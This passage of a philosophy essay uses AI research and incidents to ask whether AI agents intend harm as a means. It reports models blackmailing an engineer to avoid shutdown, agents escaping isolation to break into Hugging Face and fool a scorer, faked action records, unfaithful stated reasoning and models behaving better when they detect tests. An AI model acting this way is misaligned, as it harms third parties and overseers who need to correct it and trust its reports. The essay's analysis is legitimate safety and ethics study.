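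Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to notice a thought. The experimenters also checked that the injections didn't simply make the model more inclined to answer "yes", by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Random vectors had to be much stronger before the model noticed anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. When the experimenters didn't explain about injected thoughts and just asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

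These results bear on the argument that models only imitate people. A good imitator would report thoughts whether or not it had them, and Anthropic found roughly this in models trained only to predict text. These models often claimed to notice an injected thought when there was none, and overall did no better than chance. Later training accounted for the better performance of other models, though the experiments don't show exactly which part of that training was responsible.

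### Telling its own words from inserted ones

In the experiment that matters most for the means principle, researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Instead of letting it answer, they wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", where its answer would go. They then asked whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Claude usually replied that it was an accident.

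Claude could have reached this answer in two ways. It might have reread the conversation and judged, as any reader could, that "bread" was an odd response to the sentence. Or it might have checked "bread" against what it had been about to say. To find out which it had done, the experimenters left the text unchanged but added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations before the inserted word, as though it had been thinking about bread. Claude then tended to say that it had meant the word. In one case it made up a strange explanation of why bread had come to mind, then backed away from it.

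The experimenters repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and several other models showed it at lower rates. Adding the representation only after the inserted word didn't produce a similar effect. So the more capable models answer the question by using a record of what they were going to say, as well as by reading the text.

Anscombe's followers can welcome this result, because the model's answer depends partly on a state that an observer of the conversation can't see. But the experiment also shows that the resemblance to practical knowledge is limited. The model accepts "bread" as its own word when the earlier state matches it, even though that state did not help produce it. The model is a bit like a shopper who finds butter in her basket, sees it on her list, and concludes, usually correctly, that she put it there.

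People also misreport the reasons for their choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed volunteers photographs of two faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. Using a card trick, they then handed over the photograph the volunteer had rejected and asked for the reasons for the choice. Most of the time the volunteers didn't notice the switch, and they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. If a person can fail this test and still have chosen on purpose, a model's failure doesn't show that it never intends anything. These failures do show that the statement "I meant to do that" is weak evidence on its own, whether it comes from a model or a person.

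The experiment also tested something much simpler than the alarm case. The model reported whether it had meant a single word, whereas the controller would have to report why it took a step in a plan, namely that it cut the power in order to set off the alarm. A report of that kind would need representations of whole statements, which the paper mentions its methods haven't yet dealt with.

### Written reasons that leave out the reason

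Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, but Friedman and Duede warn that this text is often a misleading report of the models' reasons. They cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models multiple-choice questions along with worked examples. In some sets of examples, the researchers arranged the options so that the right answer was always (A). Models given these examples chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote out arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

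Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length. The experimenters added a hint about the answer to the question and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. In most of these cases, the models' written reasoning left out the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39% of the time.

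A model can misdescribe its own workings even when it has nothing to gain from leaving a reason out. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, then combining the two. When asked how it did this, Claude described the usual school method of carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

The classic evidence about people is similar. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the knit or the quality. None of them mentioned the pair's position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all of them denied that it could have mattered.

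But the shoppers were mistaken only about why they preferred one pair to another, not about the fact that they were choosing stockings and trying to find the best ones. Anscombe's practical knowledge covers only the purpose for which someone acts, and she would have said that the influence of the stockings' position is a cause that the shoppers, like anyone else, would have to discover by observation. A hint in a question is harder to classify. If a model used the hint as evidence about the right answer, the hint was one of its reasons, and the model failed to state it. If the hint only changed the probabilities of the answers, it was a cause, like the position of the stockings.

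Some of the research on self-knowledge that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reviews is more encouraging. Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to make choices according to randomly generated weights, so that one feature of an option might count twice as much as another. The models could then state these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made them better at it. But when Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally suitable rules they would use in a given case, the models did only slightly better than chance. A controller might therefore report fairly accurately how much it generally values the resident's life but explain poorly why it cut the power tonight.

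### Words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a way to look for thoughts that a model could put into words but hasn't. The method measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model goes on to say. Let h be the activation at some layer and position in the text. Changing h slightly changes the final layer at that position and every later one. The experimenters averaged this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts to get a matrix for each layer,

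J = average of ∂(final layer, here or later) / ∂h.

To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the step that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into word probabilities. The reading is softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where norm rescales Jh, W holds the weights that score each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. Averaging J over many texts separates a general readiness to use a word from whatever makes the word likely in one particular text.

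When asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 just counted to five, while the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the experimenters suppressed the states that this method finds, models could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. So these states seem to help the model reason, and aren't just candidates for the next word.

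Unspoken aims also showed up in the lists. Anthropic had trained one model to pander to the biases of the systems that scored its answers, and its lists included "reward" and "bias". Another model tended to write malicious code, and its lists included "secretly" and "trick". The experimenters had trained these faults into the models, so they knew roughly what to look for. It would be harder to find the aim of a controller that had picked up a harmful plan by itself.

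It would also be hard to tell an aim from an expectation. The lists consist of single words, and a list with "ventilator" and "alarm" on it could belong to a controller in the alarm case, or to one in the rerouting case that was considering the risk to the resident. Chalmers wanted a log that would record whether something was a goal or a judgment, and these lists don't. To find out, an investigator would have to intervene. The method allows her to exchange the shares of two words in an activation, so she could swap "ventilator" for "freezer" and see whether the controller stopped the freezer in the empty house. If it did, the representation was determining which device the controller targeted.

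In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lists, apparently because the model recognized that it was in a test. When the experimenters removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it hadn't shown before. So a controller that leaves the battery alone during an inspection may be doing so because it is being inspected. We would need to know what situation it thought it was in before we could say that it wasn't aiming at the harm.

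The most suggestive result for Anscombe's account comes from a method called counterfactual reflection training. The experimenters trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but didn't train it to behave differently otherwise. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared on its lists. When the experimenters removed the corresponding representations, most of the improvement disappeared. The answer the model would give if asked "Why?" was therefore connected to its behaviour even when nobody asked.

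The paper takes no position on whether any of this involves experience, and it describes several limits of its method. The method misses ideas that take more than one fragment to express, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also can't find a plan the model is unable to express, because it starts from what the model can put into words.

### Which accounts gain

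These experiments help the causal definitions most. Without changing the prompt, experimenters can suppress "rabbit" and watch the line change, which tests the kind of dependence that interested Ward and colleagues. The Sokoban agent also reduces the worry that such definitions literally apply only to software with an explicit search.

Planning theorists can point to output features that represent later words and constrain the words leading up to them. They can also argue that a state hasn't settled anything if it competes with two others for control of every word. But the optimizer in the alarm case would violate the means principle without settling anything either, so this objection counts more against models having intentions for the future than against models acting with an aim.

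The finding that function vectors for one concept can differ so much between formats is least troubling for interpretivists, because they never expected each belief or desire to match a single state inside the system. Friedman and Duede's call for evidence from behaviour across settings is close to what Dennett would recommend. Interpretivists would be more troubled if the system's conduct changed with the format.

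The "rabbit" feature is a problem for the view that models only imitate intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that models can't have even an implicit intention, a connection between an inner representation and what the speaker says. The feature looks like exactly that connection, so they have to argue that it doesn't represent rabbits, or the word "rabbit", to the model at all. The experiments don't threaten the imitation view on the question of whose aim a model acts on. Altering an activation can show that a representation of the ventilator's failure made the controller cut the power, but not whether the aim behind the act was the controller's own or the city's, and nobody has yet suggested an experiment that would show this.

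## Harm done by AI agents and the motives ascribed to them

The grid controller is imaginary, but AI companies have published records of language-model agents that blackmailed a man in a simulated office and of others that broke into a real company's computers. Investigators have said what they think the agents were after. The agents that blackmailed the man plainly needed to put pressure on him, though he was a character in a test. In the break-in at the real company, it is much harder to name a harm to anyone that the agents needed.

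### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025, Anthropic released a case study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which it placed models from many developers in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some of the models behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) returned to these scenarios in *Teaching Claude Why* to find out why the models behaved this way.

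In one quoted example, the model handles a company's email, and its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Email is its only tool. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that the wipe would end their ability to serve their goal, and that the best response was to "leverage the compromising information about Kyle's affair". The model in the example admits that this could be blackmail, but decides that the stakes are high. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

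Blackmail is a good case for the means principle because a threat works only if its victim fears something. The model's plan depends on Kyle's fear, as the plan of Nagel's rescuer depends on the child's cries. But exposing the affair would remove Kyle's reason to obey, so the plan works best if the model never has to carry out its threat. A retrained model in the same examples considers and rejects a different plan, which is to tell the company's leaders about the affair in order to undermine Kyle and delay the wipe. In that plan, the damage to his reputation would be the means.

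The quoted reasoning is some evidence that the model meets the first of the three demands, that the harm be part of why the agent chose the act. A count of threats doesn't test the second, readiness to adjust, because it doesn't show what a model would do if its first threat failed. An experimenter could have Kyle reply that his wife already knows, and see whether the model searches his email for another secret. The third demand, that the aim be the model's own, is harder to judge. The model chose the threat to serve a goal the experimenters gave it, like the friend who steals a car to get you to the airport. But Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the behaviour gives a reason to hesitate before attributing the aim to the model.

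### Acting out a story

They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, and concluded that the training had mostly just failed to discourage it. Nearly all the training that taught Claude 4 models to be harmless consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When a prompt gave the models an office setting, an inbox and a threat, they fell back on what they had learned from their original training text, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what an AI in such a story would do.

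One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate under its own name was still quite high. The other is that Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on a large set of fiction about AIs that behave well and documents about the constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories targeted blackmail.

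This supports the view that models imitate purposeful characters, though learning by imitation doesn't rule out having an aim. The finding is more relevant to whose aim it was, because a plan that depends on the name in the prompt looks more like part of a role the model was playing than a settled purpose of its own.

Later training seems to have stopped Claude models from resorting to blackmail in this test. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, meaning it never blackmailed, though these are the company's own figures for its own models. A good score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

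How the models improved bears on whether they respond to harm as a reason. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an AI declined to do wrong lowered its average rate of misconduct across three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values lowered it to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

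After this training, a model in Kyle's office lists its options, declines to blackmail Kyle because that would violate his privacy and manipulate him through threats, and accepts the wipe. Nagel thinks harm should figure in deliberation this way, by pushing the agent away. But the model might also be following a rule against blackmail without giving any weight to what happens to Kyle.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) shows why following rules should be distinguished from avoiding harm. In most tests, the option that follows the rules is also the less harmful one, so the paper uses scenarios in which the two conflict. Following a written approval procedure would let a loss fall on someone absent, while openly departing from it would prevent the loss without benefiting the agent. Two AI raters from different companies checked the scenarios, and 264 of the 270 passed. The tendency that had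 restrained models in the other tests favored following the rule, even when this led to harm. A model with this tendency could refuse to blackmail Kyle every time and still be indifferent to him.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

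METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines what the agents did and why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

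Their tasks came from a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and return a secret string as proof. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the string without breaking in, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained improperly. They spent days trying to fool the scorer and hoped that Hugging Face's systems held clues to how it worked. OpenAI hadn't set up a transcript check, so the scorer would have accepted the answer they already had.

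### How METR judged the motive

Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. In August, METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, not to steal answers.

METR's most direct evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system read their transcripts and labelled every motive they expressed.

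| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Since nearly every agent mentioned both the scorer and solutions, these counts can't show which mattered more. The system also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that its staff had no time to check the classifications carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated them.

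The agents' conduct gives better support. If they had only wanted the answers, most of them would have had little reason to attack anyone after the first night, because they could already generate the string for any task. Many were also sure that their own task had no legitimate solution. Their continued effort makes sense if they were worried about the scorer. An interpretivist would make this kind of inference, which doesn't depend on any particular sentence in an agent's reasoning.

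One coordinating agent also behaved as this explanation predicts. It hoped that Hugging Face's network connected to the programs the agents had to attack, and it assigned others to look for a link. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest. METR adds that the transcript ends soon afterwards, so the agent may have run out of time.

Individual cases provide weaker evidence of a single clear motive. Many agents did not know exactly how the attack would help and only hoped to find something worth sharing. One of the main coordinators reasoned that other agents' hidden records might contain something new even if all their attempts had failed.

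### What the intruders needed

The agents needed to do only some of the harm that a break-in can cause. They had to get past Hugging Face's security and read private material, but they didn't need to cause trouble for its staff or put its users at risk. By Ward and colleagues' test, the agents didn't intend the staff's trouble, because they would have had just as much reason to break in if that trouble had been certain to happen anyway. They did intend to get the clues about the scorer, because they would have had much less reason to break in if those clues had been certain to reach them anyway.

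One could object that reading someone's private records without permission is itself the harm, and that the agents certainly aimed at that. This is the closeness problem: a burglar who reads a diary can't say that he only meant to look at ink on paper. But he may not care whether the owner consents, and there is evidence that the agents didn't. On the day before the main attack, some asked for access to private datasets, and a few received it. Permission would have served their purpose as well as intrusion, whereas a blackmailer needs his victim to be afraid.

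Some agents also avoided damage that would not have helped their plans. One found that it could restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines but did not, citing "huge ethical risks". It still went on exploring with stolen credentials. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also denied that the models had acted with malicious intent.

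The intrusion was a means, and most of the harm to people was a side effect. The strict prohibition on harming a *person* as a means applies only if the loss of privacy counts as harming someone in that way. This hardly excuses the agents, since fooling a test is a very poor reason to harm people even as a side effect. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking.

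As for the three demands, the agents' pursuit of information explains the intrusion fairly well. They were also ready to adjust, since they looked for ways round the obstacles that Hugging Face's systems put up, but they did this to gain access. Nothing comparable shows them adjusting to make anyone suffer, and the agent that spared the machines is slight evidence to the contrary.

The purpose seems more the agents' own here than in Kyle's office. Their instructions were to pass the test using only the specified flaw, so nobody at OpenAI had given them the purpose of breaking into another company. But some of them took that purpose from other agents. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated messages from other agents as instructions. Few could have been unaware of the plan, like the pilot who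 receives only coordinates, since 97 of the 100 mentioned the scorer.

### Sacrificing other agents' runs

The closest parallel to the two grid cases is how the agents treated one another. To learn more about how the test worked, some agents recruited others to run experiments that put the recruits' own tasks at risk. In some experiments, a volunteer shut down the program it was supposed to attack, hoping that an easier version would replace it. The volunteer would be better off if this worked and would almost certainly fail its task if it didn't, so its failure was a side effect of the experiment.

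Other experiments could gather information only when a volunteer submitted its work, which ended its run. The volunteer therefore had to give up its remaining time for the experiment to produce anything. One agent with a very large budget left objected in its reasoning that it would be throwing away its chance for the sake of the team. Other agents told it to go ahead, and it eventually decided the sacrifice was rational. METR could not determine how the experiment turned out.

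In this episode, some agents needed another agent to end its run early, and pressed it when it hesitated. It is doubtful that ending a run early can harm a language-model agent in any sense that matters morally, and the volunteer agreed to it. Still, the episode shows agents reasoning about another party's loss as part of a plan. The attack on Hugging Face does not show agents reasoning this way about the company's staff.

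### Contrived scenes and unreliable reasons

Critics can object that the blackmail scenarios are contrived, since the experimenters gave the model a strong goal and a threat to it, and left a secret in the inbox for it to find. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) used more realistic tasks with little prompting, and found that agents seldom broke the rules to get a job done. They did so more often when the shortcut was more useful or indispensable, and this mattered more than raising the stakes or telling the agent that its existence was under threat. The paper reports no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

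Even a contrived case can show that a model can choose harm as a means, since one real instance would be enough. We would also expect an agent that chooses acts for their results to be sensitive to how useful those acts are. But the experiments on this sensitivity concern broken policies, and an agent can break a policy without hurting anyone.

A model may also realize that it is being tested, which could distort the result in either direction. Anthropic's experiments on unspoken words suggest that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. But if Kutasov and colleagues are right about the dramatic story, a model that takes the scene for fiction may behave worse. Such a model would resemble the actor who knows that the bottle contains coloured water. On the causal definitions, a model that believes Kyle is a character doesn't intend to frighten a real man.

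The agents in the Hugging Face incident don't have this excuse. They knew that they were in a test and that Hugging Face was outside it. When one considered emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, it described him as a "real researcher", worried that it might be manipulating him, and asked the other agents for consent. Another agent refused, and the first one dropped the idea. An agent can therefore recognize a test and still understand that the people at risk are real.

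Both investigations rely partly on stated reasoning, which often leaves out what influenced a model. In METR's case, at least 7% of the transcripts also contained records of actions that the agents had faked, though METR found only small trials of the technique. The agents showed no similar interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. This makes a deliberate cover story less likely, but the agents could still be mistaken about themselves.

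METR's staff also delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. They suspect that its account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable, so the 97 and the 60 deserve less confidence than the fact that the agents kept working after they had the answer.

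### Studies that measure conduct

Several studies test parts of the distinction between means and side effects. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether an agent will use extra fuel when that is the only way to avoid killing animals, which its instructions never mention. The deaths are a side effect of the agent's task, and Walzer thinks the tactical bomber must similarly accept extra risk to reduce the civilian deaths he causes as a side effect. Killing the animals doesn't help the agent with its task, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would kill them as a means.

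*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) turns Ward and colleagues' method of guaranteeing an outcome into sets of test questions, and reports that language models can show consistent intentions to bring about helpful, harmless or instrumentally useful outcomes. This is broader evidence than a single altered conversation about aspirin. A test of whether an agent intends harm, though, would have to use a guaranteed outcome that hurts somebody.

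Studies that ask models for moral verdicts measure what the models say, which may differ from what they do. *HarvestBench* notes that earlier benchmarks that question models about animals also capture what models say. A model could condemn the terror bomber in conversation and still disable the battery, or approve of him and leave the battery alone.

### A proposed experiment

This proposed experiment would keep the task and the harm the same but change how the harm relates to the goal. A language-model agent has to finish a report by morning. A colleague is running a long calculation on the company's computers and will lose a week's work if it fails. In the side-effect version, stopping her calculation frees the computing power that the report needs. In the means version, the freed power doesn't help with the report, but whenever a calculation fails, the company's system releases a reserve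 machine that the agent can use for the report.

The experimenter then adds the equivalent of the battery, a backup that instantly resumes the calculation elsewhere. In the side-effect version, the agent gets its computing power and the colleague loses nothing. In the means version, the system registers no failure, so the reserve machine stays locked unless the agent disables the backup.

| What guides the agent | Means version, no backup | Means version, with backup | Side-effect version, with backup |
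|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the failure to get the reserve machine | Stops the calculation | Disables the backup and stops the calculation | Stops the calculation and leaves the backup alone |
| A habit of stopping other work when power is short | Stops the calculation | Stops the calculation and misses the deadline | Stops the calculation and leaves the backup alone |
| Respect for the means principle | Leaves the calculation running | Leaves both alone | Stops the calculation, which costs her nothing |

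Only the first kind of agent disables the backup. But an agent might leave it alone for other reasons, such as not understanding how the reserve works or giving up easily. So the experimenter should ask the model in a separate conversation what would happen if the calculation failed, and should include a harmless obstacle that takes as many steps to clear as the backup takes to disable. If the agent clears the harmless obstacle but leaves the backup in place, the harm is at least part of the reason.

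The agent's choice could also depend on a rule, as *Principled Under Pressure* suggests, so the instructions should neither permit nor forbid stopping other people's work. The experimenter could add a calculation that nobody needs and see whether the agent stops that one instead of the colleague's.

A model should be less likely to treat an ordinary office task as a drama than the scenario with Kyle's secret, but the experimenter should still repeat the task many times with different names and wordings. If she has access to the network, she could also alter the state that represents the failure, as in the experiments on inner plans. She could then ask the same model, in a fresh conversation, whether stopping the calculation would be wrong in each version, and compare its answers with what it did.

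## Whether a constraint on harm needs real intentions

In the proposed experiment, the colleague loses a week's work if the agent stops her calculation, whether the agent needs the calculation to fail or only needs the computing power. Some philosophers think this difference in aims would not affect what the agent may do, even if the agent were a person. They think intentions help us judge people but don't make acts permissible or impermissible. If they are right, any constraint on using people has to rest on something other than intentions, and a machine without a mind might be able to breach it.

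### Thomson's doctor

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a patient in such pain that death would be better for her. Only a lethal dose of morphine will stop the pain. According to the doctrine of double effect, a doctor may give the dose to relieve the pain but not to kill. So if the only doctor available would be aiming at the death, or can't tell what she is aiming at, the patient has to go on suffering. Thomson thought this couldn't be right, and concluded that a doctor's intention "has no bearing on whether it is morally permissible for her to act" (quoted in Frugé 2019, *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*).

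Frugé describes two pilots who bomb the same munitions factory, both expecting the raid to cripple an aggressor and kill civilians nearby. One wants to destroy the factory and the other wants the civilians dead. It seems odd that whether the raid is permissible should depend on who is flying. The grid case can include a similar pair if either the freed electricity or the alarm would save the five patients. One controller cuts the power to free the electricity, and another cuts it to trigger the alarm. Both open the same switch and the same resident dies, so an engineer who may let one controller go ahead seems to have no reason to stop the other.

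The philosopher Frances Kamm argues at greater length that a doctor may relieve pain with a drug she knows will kill, if death is the lesser evil for her patient. The doctor may also deliberately cause a patient a lesser evil when only that will secure a greater medical good for him, for example by hurting him to keep him from falling into a permanent coma. When death is a lesser evil, it is morally like any other lesser evil, so she may deliberately cause death to end the pain. This argument depends on the same person receiving both the harm and the benefit, and Frugé notes that it is less plausible for the pilots. It doesn't help the controller either, since the resident dies for other people's benefit.

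T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) suggests why the doctrine seems right to so many people. We can use a moral principle to decide what to do or to criticise how somebody else decided. A pilot deciding whether he may bomb a school has to consider the facts about the school. If it has no military use, nothing justifies the raid, because the demoralising effect of children's deaths cannot justify killing them. His intentions don't affect whether he may bomb it. They matter when we criticise him, because they show what he treated as a reason.

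Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, also denies that intentions affect permissibility, but he thinks the best-known arguments for this view fail. One argument is that people can't choose their intentions, so a rule about intentions would demand the impossible. Markoč replies that we can choose to act for a particular reason. (The argument is even weaker for machines, since engineers can change a controller's goal by changing its scores.) He also rejects the arguments that the doctrine confuses judgments of acts with judgments of people, and that it would be odd to consider one's own intentions when deciding what to do. He thinks the best evidence for his view is that every attempt to justify the opposite view has failed.

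Markoč also distinguishes what matters in itself from what matters as a sign of something else. A vicious character, for example, may be a sign that someone will hurt people later. A city that accepted Thomson's view would therefore still have a reason to run the battery test, because the result would be a sign of what the controller will do later.

### Judging the justification

William FitzPatrick, whose work Frugé discusses, defends the doctrine as a test of justifications, not actual intentions. On his view, an act is permissible if a sufficiently worthy end justifies it and an agent could pursue that end through the act without intending anything illicit as a means. The pilot who hates civilians may therefore bomb the factory, because another pilot could fly the same mission for a good reason. Bombing a school with no military use has no such justification.

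On FitzPatrick's test, the grid controller may cut the power in the rerouting case if saving five people is a good enough reason, since that justification does not rely on using the resident. In the alarm case, every justification for the cut depends on the ventilator's failure. The cases differ in how the city has wired its alarm, not in what is inside the controller. The test therefore gives the same result for a model-free controller, which cuts the power out of habit, as for one that searches for a plan.

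Frugé objects that if one possible good intention is enough to make an act permissible, one possible bad intention should be enough to make it impermissible. The factory raid could result from either, so it would be both permissible and impermissible. He sees no reason to give good intentions priority. But FitzPatrick's proposal concerns justifications, and it is easier to defend giving good justifications priority over bad ones. A theorem with one valid proof is true however many invalid proofs people have offered. Likewise, the raid has a good justification even if some pilots would fly it for bad reasons. This reply leaves intention with almost no role, though, because permissibility then depends on whether the justification relies on a harm.

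### Closeness and Quinn's answer

The justification in the alarm case may not rely on a harm. The controller needs the ventilator to fail but doesn't need the resident to die, so on the causal definitions it doesn't intend her death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this closeness problem with two operations on pregnant women. Defenders of double effect often say that a doctor who performs an abortion to save the mother intends the fetus's death, while a doctor who removes a cancerous womb only foresees it. But the death seems to be either a regretted side effect of both operations or part of the means in both, and no clear solution to this problem has emerged.

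We might say that an agent intends any harm that follows closely enough from what it needs. Whether the controller intends the resident's death would then depend on how long she can live without the ventilator. If she could breathe unaided for six hours while a nurse drove over, the plan would work just as well and would barely harm her. There is no obvious number of minutes at which the controller starts to intend her death. A generous standard of closeness would also imply that the tactical bomber intends to kill the depot's neighbours, who die almost as soon as the bombs destroy the depot.

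The philosopher Warren Quinn instead dropped the requirement that the agent intend the harm. In what he called direct agency, harm comes to people at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something that furthers his purpose through their involvement. The harm itself need not be useful. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, a terror bomber might say that he needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. On Quinn's view this is no defence, because the bomber is still using them. Quinn thought direct agency could be justified, but only by a greater benefit than harm caused in other ways would need.

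Whether this covers the alarm case depends on how the alarm works.

| What sets off the alarm | Does the plan need the resident's involvement? | Does it need her death? |
|---|---|---|
| The ventilator stops, with or without a patient | No | No |
| The ventilator stops while a patient is attached | Yes | No |
| The patient dies | Yes | Yes |

A rule against intended killing applies only if the alarm responds to a death. Quinn's rule also applies if the alarm requires an attached patient. But if the alarm would sound for a ventilator running in an empty house, neither rule applies, because the resident is as irrelevant to the plan as the depot's neighbours are to the tactical bomber's.

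Fiona Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* suggests a similar puzzle. In the familiar footbridge case, someone pushes a heavy man onto the track because his body will stop a runaway trolley. In Woollard's version, the person pushed is inside a large metal sphere whose weight stops the trolley. An empty sphere would work equally well, but it is hard to believe that this makes pushing the occupied one much better. Quinn's defenders could reply that anyone who pushes the sphere is moving the person inside it, and that a ventilator is so bound up with a patient's breathing that stopping it does something to her. They would then need to explain which objects this reply covers, since few would say that stopping her freezer counts as doing something to her.

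The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that Quinn's rule is too broad. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades involves himself directly, and if somebody else had shoved him, we would say that person intended the harm as a means. So the rule treats the soldier's sacrifice as suspect, along with some killings in self-defence. One can answer that the soldier consents and that Quinn allows exceptions, but then consent explains part of the moral difference, and it would distinguish the soldier from the resident whatever the controller intends.

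Quinn's rule changes what the agent must intend, but it still requires the agent to involve the victim deliberately. So if machines intend nothing, they can't breach it.

### A constraint that ignores aims

To remove intention altogether, we could ask only whether the victim contributes causally to the good. Roughley's bomber, whose raid ends the war because of deaths he hadn't planned to use, shows why this can't depend on how things turn out. But we can ask what the act was likely to achieve at the time. Let S₁ be the number of patients we would expect the cut to save if the resident is at home, and S₀ the number if she is away and everything in the house is running as usual. Her contribution is

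S₁ − S₀.

In the rerouting case this is 5 − 5 = 0, since the house's power is just as useful without her. If the alarm works only when a patient is attached, it is 5 − 0 = 5. The result would be the same for the model-free controller, which has no idea that the resident exists. (An alarm that also works in an empty house again gives 0, so the closeness problem survives the removal of intention.)

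A storm that brings down the power line would give the same numbers, though, and nobody thinks the storm has wronged anyone. Woollard discusses this limit on the rule that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. People have no claim against rain or lightning, because such a claim would either mean nothing or require other people to protect them from the weather. A driverless car isn't much like lightning or a driver. Woollard thinks we could decide to treat it as an agent, which would give people a claim against being harmed by it. She regards this as a legitimate extension of moral practice, since we already count drivers as doing what their cars do, even when the drivers stay still.

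Extending the constraint needs a justification. Woollard distinguishes defences of the rule about doing harm that appeal to features of the victim from those that appeal to features of the agent, and some appeal to both. Nagel's defence of the means principle is agent-centred, since it objects to an agent's being guided by harm. Under the causal version, even the model-free controller violates the constraint, although harm doesn't guide it at all. A victim-centred defence appeals to the resident's claim not to serve as a resource for others, which doesn't depend on what is operating the switch. Markoč considers defences based on respect, inviolability and autonomy and rejects them all, so anyone who adopts the causal version replaces Nagel's explanation with another contested one.

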